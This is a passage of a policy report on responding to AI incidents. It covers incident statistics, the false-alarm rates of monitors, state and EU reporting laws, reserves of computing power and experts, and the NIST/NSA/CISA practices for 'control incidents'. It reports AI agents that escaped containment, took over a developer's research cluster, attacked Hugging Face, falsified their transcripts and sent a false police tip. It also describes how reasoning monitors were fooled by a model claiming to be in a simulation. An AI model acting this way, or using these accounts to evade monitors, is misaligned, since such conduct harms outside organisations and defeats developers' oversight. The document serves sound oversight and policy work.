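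Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the news stayed flat while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing use, rather than growing danger, explained the incidents. The fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the danger per mile may have stayed the same.

Since the statistics alone had failed, the researchers argue that experts should decide the phase, using the data as one input. They tried this themselves by reading the news-based reports and identified three turning points: robotaxi company Waymo's first California incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. This is a weak test because there was no independent panel and the researchers already knew how the industry had developed. They also concede that the changes they found were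 in the amount of driving, not in its danger. The six phases are a useful vocabulary, but nobody has yet shown that experts can apply them reliably.

Knowing the phase also helps only if somebody can act on it. Uber immediately suspended its self-driving cars after a fatal crash in 2018. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfakes, where the adjusted level of incidents jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data. Users had copied the software thousands of times, and no company could recall it. Similarly, a developer can more easily suspend an agent running on its own machines than a model that users have downloaded.

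### A false-alarm example

Serious incidents are rare, so even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Anthropic's first review found three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs. Suppose a monitor flags all six of those runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 141,000. It would raise 1,410 false alarms and 6 real ones, so only 1 alarm in 236 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 23,500.

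Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,416 alarms would take an analyst about six weeks, which may well be worth doing. By the earlier rule for issuing warnings, acting on an alarm with a 1 in 236 chance of being real is worthwhile if the harm prevented is more than 235 times the loss from a false alarm. A ten-minute review easily passes that test when it could catch a break-in at another company that would otherwise go unnoticed, but halting all of a developer's training on the same evidence probably doesn't.

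A further check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second monitor also caught all six runs, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 1,410 false alarms, about 14 false alarms would remain, and 6 of the roughly 20 remaining alarms would be real.

Anthropic ran its larger search in two stages. The first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, and no others as severe. At ten minutes per transcript, that review would have taken more than 750 people a full year, so a developer on this scale has little choice but to use AI.

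An AI monitor can make the same mistake as the model it watches. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, those that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, although Anthropic built and tested all of these monitors with the incidents already in mind.

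### What the laws require

A developer that finds an incident may then have to report it to a government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, has yet to take full effect (see the table's last row).

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | Must the recipient act? |
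|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Access to or theft of model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours (to an appropriate authority) if death or serious injury is imminent | It must review reports, but has no duty to contain the incident |
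| New York | The same incidents as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty to contain the incident |
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Yes, it must take appropriate measures within seven days |

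The EU separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. In California, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

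These thresholds are high. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's thresholds. This is unsurprising given the law's wording, since nobody was hurt and nobody stole any weights. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because some of the agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but the state would also have had to find that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The first American law written for such events therefore did not require anyone to report the year's most closely studied AI security incident.

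OpenAI has asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not an agent that takes over its own developer's servers, as OpenAI's agents did a week before they attacked anyone else.

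Much of what governments currently hear about AI incidents is reported voluntarily. In October, Anthropic described milder cases in which Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company briefed the White House, notified each agency, and judged that the cases had done minimal harm. Such reports are useful, but the developer chooses what to include.

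California also has to decide what to do with the reports it receives. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list how to sort incident information among the choices still open, and want the state to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, points to a larger gap: no federal plan sets out what should happen once a system crosses a threshold of dangerous capability.

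### Notice within 24 hours

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving the recipient of incident reports both more reports and the power to act on them. It suggests that every developer should write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security, made up of specific claims and evidence for each. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws, and support this with evidence that such people did no better with the model than without it.

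An incident is then any event that weakens one of the claims. Suppose the developer discovers that an attacker is using the model to learn how to intercept communications at an electricity substation. This contradicts one of the claims, so the developer must notify a government agency at once, and within 24 hours at the latest. If the danger is immediate, the agency coordinates containment. Afterwards it can demand documents and access to the model to find the cause, and order any developer with the same weakness to change its safety procedures.

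Ortega's definition saves time because the developer does most of the thinking in advance. The OECD's definition of a serious hazard covers events that "could plausibly lead to" grave harm, and on-call staff may be unable to judge that at night without an expert on, say, water systems. Under Ortega's test, they only have to compare the event with a list of claims. The test also covers near misses, as nuclear rules do. In 2024 an American plant had to notify the NRC because a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown.

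Ortega's regime covers only models that a developer has released to the public. It would have missed most of the activity in the July attack, which came from a research prototype, although he notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. He also leaves open how the regime would treat models that anyone can download.

### An early warning of dangerous capabilities

A government could also ask for reports of dangerous AI abilities before anyone misuses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* describes such a system, modelled partly on the disclosure of software flaws. Finders, such as company staff and outside researchers, report what they discover a model can do. A coordinator sorts the reports and passes them to defenders, who can reduce the danger.

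In the memo's example, a company finds during development that its model can discover and exploit software flaws by itself. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms that the model can find certain flaws in old systems, then arranges for infrastructure companies to use it to find and patch flaws in their own systems first. Other working groups would handle chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and loss of control. Developers would have to report test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and anyone else could report voluntarily.

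The memo proposed putting the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that manages export controls, because companies were already reporting there under Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so Congress would now have to build more of the system from scratch. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse does a related job but handles flaws that AI models find in software, not reports on what the models themselves can do.

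A capability report might have warned companies such as Hugging Face what kind of attacker to expect, but it would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents had escaped.

### Whether broad duties would swamp the recipient

The obvious objection to both proposals is that officials would receive more reports than they could read and overlook the serious ones. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published Ortega's proposal, summarises it in *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025). The summary accepts that a definition can be too wide or too narrow, and presents the national security case as a middle course.

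The number of reports depends on what "weakens" means, and Ortega does not set a standard of evidence. Suppose a popular model has 100 million conversations a day, and one in ten million weakens a claim. If the developer noticed them all, it would send ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year. If every successful trick for getting past a safeguard counted, it could send far more. If only events that disproved a claim outright counted, it might send a handful, but the agency would not learn of most near misses.

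Developers would also have a reason to make as few claims as possible. Ortega proposes that the agency review each case in advance and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would keep developers from claiming too little, but almost any misuse of the model for hacking would weaken such a broad claim, so the agency would again receive too many reports. It could limit them by asking for notice within 24 hours only when a new kind of event occurs or an event threatens immediate harm, and for a weekly summary of the rest.

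The early-warning system has a more manageable workload, because the number of mandatory reports depends on how many models companies test rather than how many people use them. The Federation of American Scientists expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, most of them from five to ten companies, and put the coordinator's initial budget at $8 million a year. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, enough for someone to read each one properly. At $8,000 each, the 3,650 incident reports from a single developer would cost about $29 million to handle.

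Capability reports could still become routine. If every new model is slightly better at hacking than the last, officials will not be able to tell from the reports which one calls for action. The memo acknowledges that its "fire alarm" is better at catching sudden jumps than gradual improvement, and suggests agreed thresholds and a priority scale like the one CISA uses for software flaws. Delay also does less harm with capability reports, which may be able to wait a week in a queue, unlike a report of an agent inside a hospital's network.

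## Reserves of computing power, experts and defensive tools

A government needs computing power, experts and software to respond to an AI incident. It can't stockpile these as it does smallpox vaccine, because chips go out of date within a few years, experts have other jobs, and a tool for finding software flaws loses much of its value once attackers have one as good. Planners therefore mostly want the right to call on other organizations' computers, experts and tools.

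### The COVID-19 computing consortium

The United States called up computing power in this way in March 2020, when government agencies, universities and companies formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to lend supercomputers and cloud services to scientists studying the virus. By October 2021 it had 43 members from several countries, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House report. Together, their machines could perform over 600 million billion calculations per second (600 petaflops). Members had reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects, on subjects such as the virus's structure, possible treatments and the delivery of medical supplies.

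The consortium had a working process within a week, partly because the National Science Foundation already had a system for reviewing proposals. Its members never signed formal agreements, which saved time at the start but limited them to research that scientists would publish, so they could do little for companies developing their own treatments. Scientists whose usual machines went to pandemic research had to put other projects on hold. The council also concluded that the consortium would have done more for patient care if it had contacted health and emergency agencies earlier.

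The number of projects measures the consortium's activity, but not how many treatments arrived sooner. A scheme that handles only publishable work would also suit AI incidents poorly, because logs from an attack may contain passwords and customers' data, and a full description of the method could help the next attacker.

### A national computing reserve

In October 2021 the National Science and Technology Council proposed a permanent version that could serve in any national emergency. It took as models the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and the merchant marine, civilian aircraft and ships that assist the military in a crisis. Owners would go on using their computers until an emergency began. A small programme office would prepare the reserve by:

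- writing criteria for activating and deactivating it, along with a set of likely scenarios
- signing agreements in advance with the owners of machines and with the agencies that might need them
- holding at least one exercise a year
- keeping staff ready to review requests and match each one to a suitable machine

A separate federal body would approve activation. The office could also ask that body to open the reserve for an emergency that met none of the criteria.

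The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the software linking the machines another $2 million. The extra computers would cost far more. Each agency taking part would need about 20 per cent more capacity than its ordinary work required, so an agency that spent $500 million a year on computing would have to spend another $100 million. The agency could use the extra machines in normal times, but would have to give up a much larger share of its system in an emergency.

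Hewlett Packard Enterprise, one of seven organisations and individuals that commented on the idea, thought owners should not be able to refuse once the reserve needed their machines. It also warned that the emergency might disable the reserve's own computers. That danger is greater with an AI incident than with a hurricane, because an attack could spread through software that many data centres share, and responders might have to switch off some of the machines they had hoped to borrow. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own research clusters.

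The council left the details to a new group of agencies. In June 2026, nearly five years after the blueprint, the White House gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for supplying national security agencies with enough computing power. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for high-security computing facilities and a range for testing AI, but it does not mention the 2021 reserve or any arrangement for drawing on computers owned by others. Some of the earlier planning may have survived elsewhere.

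### OpenAI's case for strategic compute

OpenAI had lobbied for government computing less than two weeks before the memorandum. In a 26 May letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff, ready to run the most advanced models. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the crude oil that the US government stores in case supplies are interrupted. His main argument was that models improve within months while data centres take much longer to build, so a government that waits for a dangerous new model before ordering chips will get them too late. He gave the example of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model securely once it became available because the laboratory already had a suitable supercomputer.

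OpenAI would gain from this policy, because the government would need models to run on the machines, and the letter presents OpenAI's cyber programmes as part of the answer. The argument about timing may still be right, but the comparison with oil is weaker. Crude oil keeps for decades and has no use in storage, whereas a chip becomes outdated but can work every day until then. Lehane acknowledges some differences. He also wants computing power for national security work in general, and his example is ordinary laboratory research, so he is in effect asking for a larger permanent fleet of machines.

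### Owning chips or calling them up

Suppose responders would need 10,000 AI chips for ten days. If the government bought the chips at $30,000 each and replaced them every four years, they would cost $75 million a year, plus electricity, buildings and staff. Renting them at $3 per chip per hour would cost $7.2 million for the ten days (10,000 chips × 240 hours × $3).

| Illustrative arrangement | Average yearly cost |
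|---|---|
| Own the chips and leave them idle between emergencies | $75 million, plus running costs |
| Rent them for one emergency a year | $7.2 million, plus any standing fee |
| Rent them for one emergency every five years | $1.44 million, plus any standing fee |
| Rent them for one emergency a year at ten times the price | $72 million, plus any standing fee |

Renting costs $720,000 a day, so buying chips solely for emergencies would make sense only if responders used them for more than 104 days a year. Renting would still be slightly cheaper if its price rose tenfold. The greater risk is that no chips are available at any price, as happened with masks in 2020. The government could pay a provider a standing fee in return for a promise to interrupt other customers in an emergency. With one emergency every five years, that fee could reach $73.6 million a year before renting cost more than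 owning chips that sit idle.

The comparison changes if the government has regular work for the chips. Renting 10,000 of them all year at $3 an hour would cost $263 million, so an owner could spend a lot on electricity and staff before renting became cheaper. An agency with 50,000 chips in regular use could buy another 10,000, the 20 per cent that the 2021 blueprint recommended, and use them every day.

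The government also has reason to own some machines for secret work, since it can't build a high-security data centre in ten days. Another reason is that a company can switch off the machines it rents out. In the 2026 memorandum, the White House told national security agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company could disable an AI system the agencies depended on.

Responders may not need anything close to 10,000 chips. Hugging Face analysed the July attack within hours on its own machines. Anthropic needed far more computing power to search 481 million transcripts for escapes, but frontier developers already have it. A public reserve would probably help most if defenders had to scan a lot of widely used software at short notice, or if a victim had no suitable machines. For investigating an attack like July's, a shortage of people seems a more serious problem than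 a shortage of computing power.

### Experts on call

Most specialists the US government would need in an AI crisis work for companies, universities and non-profit research groups. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, found that even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. If an agency had begun hiring on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI identified its agents, a specialist hired in three months would have started on 20 October, well after OpenAI shut down the last of the models involved on 29 July.

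Each of the three most promising routes also has a gap:

- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow a specialist and share the cost with the employer, but the law excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is.
- An agency can appoint a company's employee as an expert or consultant, but that person may not do work that regular staff already do.
- Schedule A, an exception to the usual competitive hiring rules, allows a wider range of duties, but the employer cannot share the cost and federal pay is far lower than the industry's.

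Security clearances add to the delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest ones can take more than a year. Only US citizens can get them, which excludes the many AI specialists in America who are foreigners. The rules on past drug use may also put off some applicants. Many people at AI companies hold shares or options in their employer, and few would want to sell them to do a few weeks' work.

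The Institute for Law & AI makes six recommendations and thinks only one of them, a national AI reserve corps, might be enough on its own. The government would vet and clear the members in advance and bring them together for regular exercises. In a crisis, it would call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. More limited options are to write crisis clauses into future contracts and to keep some outside experts on retainer so that they can start quickly.

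A reserve corps would cost much less than permanent staff. If it paid 200 members $2,000 a day for ten days of exercises a year, it would spend $4 million annually, while employing the same people full time at $400,000 each would cost $80 million. But reservists, unlike permanent staff, might not be available when called. The institute expects that employers may resist lending people when they most need those people themselves. This is less of a problem for the nuclear emergency team because many of its specialists work at government laboratories.

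Reservists from the frontier developers would also have conflicts of interest beyond owning shares. An OpenAI employee could hardly advise the government on whether OpenAI should stop a training run, and OpenAI would not want to show its systems to someone from Anthropic. A corps would therefore need enough members from universities and non-profits to investigate any developer without help from its rivals. METR and Redwood Research filled that role in the summer of 2026, but only because OpenAI invited them.

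The government has adopted part of the idea. The June memorandum gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. Officials could have met that deadline without recruiting anyone, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the reserve among the directive's achievements. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* notes that the memorandum does not explain how the government will create the reserve. The memorandum also does not settle the terms on which the government may use companies' staff and confidential knowledge.

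OPM's other recent programme, Tech Force, gives some idea of how fast the agency can bring people in. It aims to place about 1,000 early-career technologists in federal agencies for two years. In its first months it made about 200 hires, but only around 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. Over the longer period since President Trump took office, the government had lost more than 16,500 people from IT jobs. CISA alone lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. These losses would weaken a reserve too, because outside experts need permanent staff to brief them, give them access to systems and continue the work after they leave.

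Horizon, an organisation that places specialists in government, launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June 2026. It offers one-year, full-time posts in federal offices, with a salary and help with moving, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026). Despite the name, the fellows are not on call for emergencies, but when one begins they will already have an account, a manager and some knowledge of how their agency works. That could make them more useful than reservists who arrive on the third day, though somebody has to recruit a replacement for each fellow after a year.

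### A head start for defenders

AI developers can also help by letting defenders use a powerful model before attackers can. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to approved partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. It had roughly 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). OpenAI limited its GPT-5.5-Cyber model in the same way. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme is for organisations with verified cyber defence responsibilities. Through a broader programme, Daybreak, OpenAI has supported cyber defence in France, Germany and Poland, and it has given Ukraine access to tools for finding flaws, according to Rai's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*.

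In the first results from Project Glasswing, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws across all the partners. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

Mozilla's figure is the most informative because it counts repairs, not just discoveries. None of the figures measures how many attacks the programme prevented, and attackers might never have found many of these flaws.

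Repairs may well take longer than the head start. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a company's products and the company's engineers can repair ten a day. After 30 days they will have repaired 300. If 60 per cent of customers have installed the patches by then, the company will have removed only 18 per cent of the danger, counting each flaw on each customer's system equally. Doubling the number of engineers would help as much as doubling the head start, without requiring the developer to hold back its model for longer.

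A developer that gives defenders a head start only partly controls how long it lasts. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an essay by a retired US Army officer, claims that companies were soon using downloadable Chinese models with abilities like those of Mythos. If that is right, defenders had months at most before anyone could run a similar model without permission.

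President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government can use that time to protect its own systems, as Tess deBlanc-Knowles points out in a collection of comments from the Atlantic Council, a think tank (Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*). Another contributor, Jen Roberts, expects the United States to gain an advantage in attacking other countries' computers. Both could be right, because the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the scheme covers, defends American networks and spies on foreign ones. Software makers may therefore wonder whether the government will tell them about every flaw it finds. American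 investigators raised the same doubt about China after Log4Shell.

The partners have mostly been large organisations. At a congressional hearing, the subcommittee's chair said the most advanced model had been shared with "roughly 50 large companies" (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Starting there is reasonable because a repair to a popular browser protects everyone who installs it. But volunteers maintain much of the free software inside commercial products, and they may not have the time or money to act on hundreds of reports. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is meant to help by assigning engineers to the most urgent repairs. Its members include open-source partners and infrastructure companies, but the White House would not name them (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

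The executive order also asks CISA to help local governments and infrastructure operators get defensive tools, in some cases including the restricted models. Safa Shahwan Edwards, another Atlantic Council contributor, warned that access to these models does not give an organisation the capacity to use them. A small water company might not benefit much from a model alone, because it would also need someone to run the model, judge the results and change the pump controllers without interrupting the supply.

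Defenders also need access to AI models during an attack, when they have no time to apply for it. Hugging Face's investigators lost time in July because the commercial models they tried first refused to analyse malicious code. A trusted access programme could prevent such refusals if the developer had verified the team beforehand. It would be sensible for developers to give standing approval to the response teams that small organisations call for help, because checking a few hundred teams is much easier than checking every hospital and school.

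More users also means more accounts that could be stolen. The essay in Small Wars Journal recommends background checks, psychological screening and continuous monitoring for people who control the most dangerous models, and a second person's approval for the most sensitive tasks. Such checks might suit a laboratory that tests weapons-grade exploits, but they would probably exclude the volunteers who maintain free software, and a second approval could take valuable minutes during an attack.

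### Keeping services running without a network

Emergency managers in the United States usually rely on help from other regions after a hurricane or an earthquake. The essay in Small Wars Journal argues that an AI-enabled attack could strike many regions at once, so each community should be able to manage on its own for a while. It calls for local stocks of medicine, fuel, food and water, and for governments to encourage households to keep supplies, cash and backup power.

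These are also useful in a storm or an ordinary power failure, so planners can justify them without knowing how likely an AI attack is. The essay does not estimate their cost, and poorer households could not afford a generator or a wall battery without help.

Preparation requires backup plans as well as equipment. In 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries refined fuel to the US East Coast. The attack affected the company's accounting and billing, but it still disrupted deliveries. The essay suggests that a key failing may have been poor planning for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand. It recommends the American military's practice of having four ways to do anything essential: primary, alternate, contingency and last resort.

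A hospital needs ways of ordering blood that fail for different reasons. If it can order by computer, email, internet telephone or radio, a network failure leaves it with only the radio. Staff also have to know how to use the radio and how to treat patients from paper records, which younger employees may never have done. The hospital can practise both by disconnecting its ordering system for an afternoon, and reconnect it if something goes wrong.

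## Government response plans for AI incidents

Computing power, experts and backup radios help in an emergency only if somebody has decided in advance who will use them and when. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Raunak and Cihon, asked for such planning to minimise the damage to critical services when an AI system fails. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which covers one kind of failure, AI agents that act without instruction. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

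"Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence. An executive order had told agencies to use the first term in place of the second in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the company. The takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July would therefore count, even though OpenAI could argue that the planned federal reporting rule for cyber incidents did not cover it.

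The definition covers more than computer security. NIST, NSA and CISA give examples such as an agent that moves machinery without authority, contacts outsiders, or makes an unauthorised payment.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies treat an action as instructed if the agent was obeying a command that an attacker hid in a web page, or if somebody planted a hidden weakness in the model. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company without instruction.

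Early in an incident, responders may not know whether an outsider directed the agent. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, points out that the two cases can look alike but may need different investigations. Responders have to look for the attacker and the way in if there was one, and otherwise check whether other copies of the agent are doing the same thing. Stopping the agent makes sense in both cases, so they can contain it before they classify the incident.

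The agencies count an event as a near miss if there is a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed on 27 June was at least a near miss. Whether it was already an incident depends on the meaning of "significant", which the agencies largely leave to each company. They ask companies to write their own criteria and severity scores, and list a scoring system among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, two companies could grade the same event differently. Nuclear operators, by contrast, all use the same four emergency classes.

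### Ten practices in five stages

The practices build on NIST's incident response handbook, SP 800-61, and its wider cybersecurity framework. Nearly all of the practices leave the decisions to the company that runs the agents.

| Stage | Practices | What the operator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Whether the risk is low enough to start |
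| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checking and protecting the monitors | What each agent may do |
| Respond | 5. Collecting evidence; 6. Stopping the activity | Which agents to stop and what to preserve |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Whether the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Whom to tell, and how soon |

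**Prepare.** The operator assesses the risk before a training run, a test or a deployment. Senior leaders should let the work start or resume only if they are satisfied with the assessment, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. One assessment can cover several runs. The operator also writes a policy that sets the response to particular scenarios, and builds software to enforce it automatically. These preset responses are like a nuclear plant's emergency classes, and one might have stopped OpenAI's run in June if somebody had foreseen an unauthorised message board.

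The agencies say that staff should rehearse incidents, outside auditors should examine the controls, and each operator should give outsiders a way to report incidents. They also advise operators to give agents no more access than their tasks require, and to assume that agents will often find any mistake in the defences.

To detect incidents, the operator sets limits on each agent's task, watches for agents that exceed them, and prevents agents from accessing the monitors or monitoring records. It should also test the monitors, because an untested monitor may give false confidence.

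**Respond.** When something goes wrong, the operator should automatically stop the affected agents and pause similar ones, according to a law firm's summary of the practices in National Law Review. The agencies also want shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. Companies may resist these shutdowns because they halt work without any sign that an agent has misbehaved. Suppose a company rents 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each. A two-hour stop to repair a monitor would cost $60,000, while a two-week stop, as long as OpenAI's pause in August, would cost about $10 million. Short precautionary stops are therefore cheap if they prevent even an occasional long one.

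Responders should preserve the model's weights, the test environment and the logs, as far as the investigation requires. People should verify the key facts, and if AI models help with the analysis, at least one should come from a different model family. Preserving evidence can conflict with responding quickly. In early July, OpenAI's responders began rebuilding a compromised service and happened to wipe the agents' message board. Under practice 5, they would have copied the board first, and the company's leaders might then have learned what the messages meant.

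**Recover.** The operator rebuilds from copies it has verified and checks that the monitors and shutdown controls work. It should then show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Someone records the decision to restart and the risk that remains. If the incident occurred during training, the developer must also avoid remedies that reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

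This stage would have made the most difference in July. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, and other agents escaped on 8 July. A replay would have delayed the restart and required someone senior to sign off on the risk, though it might not have revealed the route those agents used.

The agencies say operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including companies it only passed through on the way to its target, and share timelines and transcripts with those companies' responders. Legally required reports, such as those to CISA, come first. After that, the agencies invite operators to tell NIST's AI centre and the NSA's security centre about control incidents and near misses, and to explain why the agent acted as it did. They also recommend giving the public details,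 where appropriate, as early as feasible.

A single incident could therefore be reported to three federal bodies and the police, but a voluntary report does not oblige any of them to contain the incident.

### Voluntary practices and the courts

No official can fine a company for ignoring the practices, but National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A victim might argue, for example, that a careful company would have checked its containment before restarting. This is a prediction by lawyers who advise companies on such risks, but courts often look at published guidance when judging what care was reasonable.

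The same prospect could make companies more secretive. Under practice 7, they should write down the risk they accepted, and after a second incident that record would help anyone suing them. National Law Review advises companies to investigate under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal protections for confidential documents. A report written that way is harder to share with victims and other developers, which companies should do under practices 8 to 10. The practices do not address this conflict or settle how companies should reconcile keeping agents' full records with privacy rules that favour deleting them.

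A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

### What victims can do

The main criticism is that the agencies wrote for developers and neglected the organisations that developers' agents attack. The co-founder of the security company Mitiga argued this in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and by the article's count there were probably more than 80. About half reached an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time, so they were not the agencies' main audience.

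Mitiga sells security to such organisations, so it stands to gain from the argument, and the higher count is the co-founder's own. The practical points are stronger. Under practice 6, a developer should revoke the credentials it controls, but only the victim can cancel an account or password that an agent has created in the victim's system. Practice 3's list of layers to monitor also omits identity records, the logs of which account did what. These are often the victim's best evidence because the agent did not write them.

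Victims may no longer have logs of an incident by the time they hear of it. Organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare incident after 84 days, six days before records from the first day would have reached that limit. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, too late for logs kept for only 90 days. Keeping logs for a year would have covered all three cases.

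The article recommends that every organisation list the agents it uses, know who is responsible for each, and write notification terms into its contracts with AI suppliers. Such terms would not have helped Hugging Face in July, because the agent that attacked it was not one it had contracted to use. The company had to treat the event as an ordinary intrusion, which NIST's handbook already covers.

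The October practices do give victims some help. Practice 8 gives them notice, a timeline and transcripts, and practice 2 gives them somewhere to send evidence. With such channels, Hugging Face could have asked the few frontier developers on 16 July whether the traces matched their machines. A small hospital would probably not have recognised its intruder as an AI agent, so it would not have known to ask. Notice also depends on the developer discovering the incident, which took the longest in most of the cases above. The criticism is therefore largely right about the first days of an attack, when a victim is on its own, but weaker about what happens after the developer has identified its agent.

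### The gaps NIST found

NIST has acknowledged that responsibilities are unclear. It held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society, and published the findings on 2 November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists coordination among developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. The findings are participants' opinions and don't measure how organisations perform, but they identify problems that the October practices only partly address.

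Responders can usually contain a hacked computer by disconnecting it. An AI agent may have access to email, a payment system and several cloud services, so disconnecting one machine may leave it able to act through other systems. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants wanted responders to contain an agent by withdrawing its permissions. For example, if an agent pays a company's suppliers, its operator could immediately cancel its right to make payments but let it keep reading invoices, so that staff can see what it was about to pay. To do this, the operator needs an up-to-date list of the agent's permissions, which many organisations may not have.

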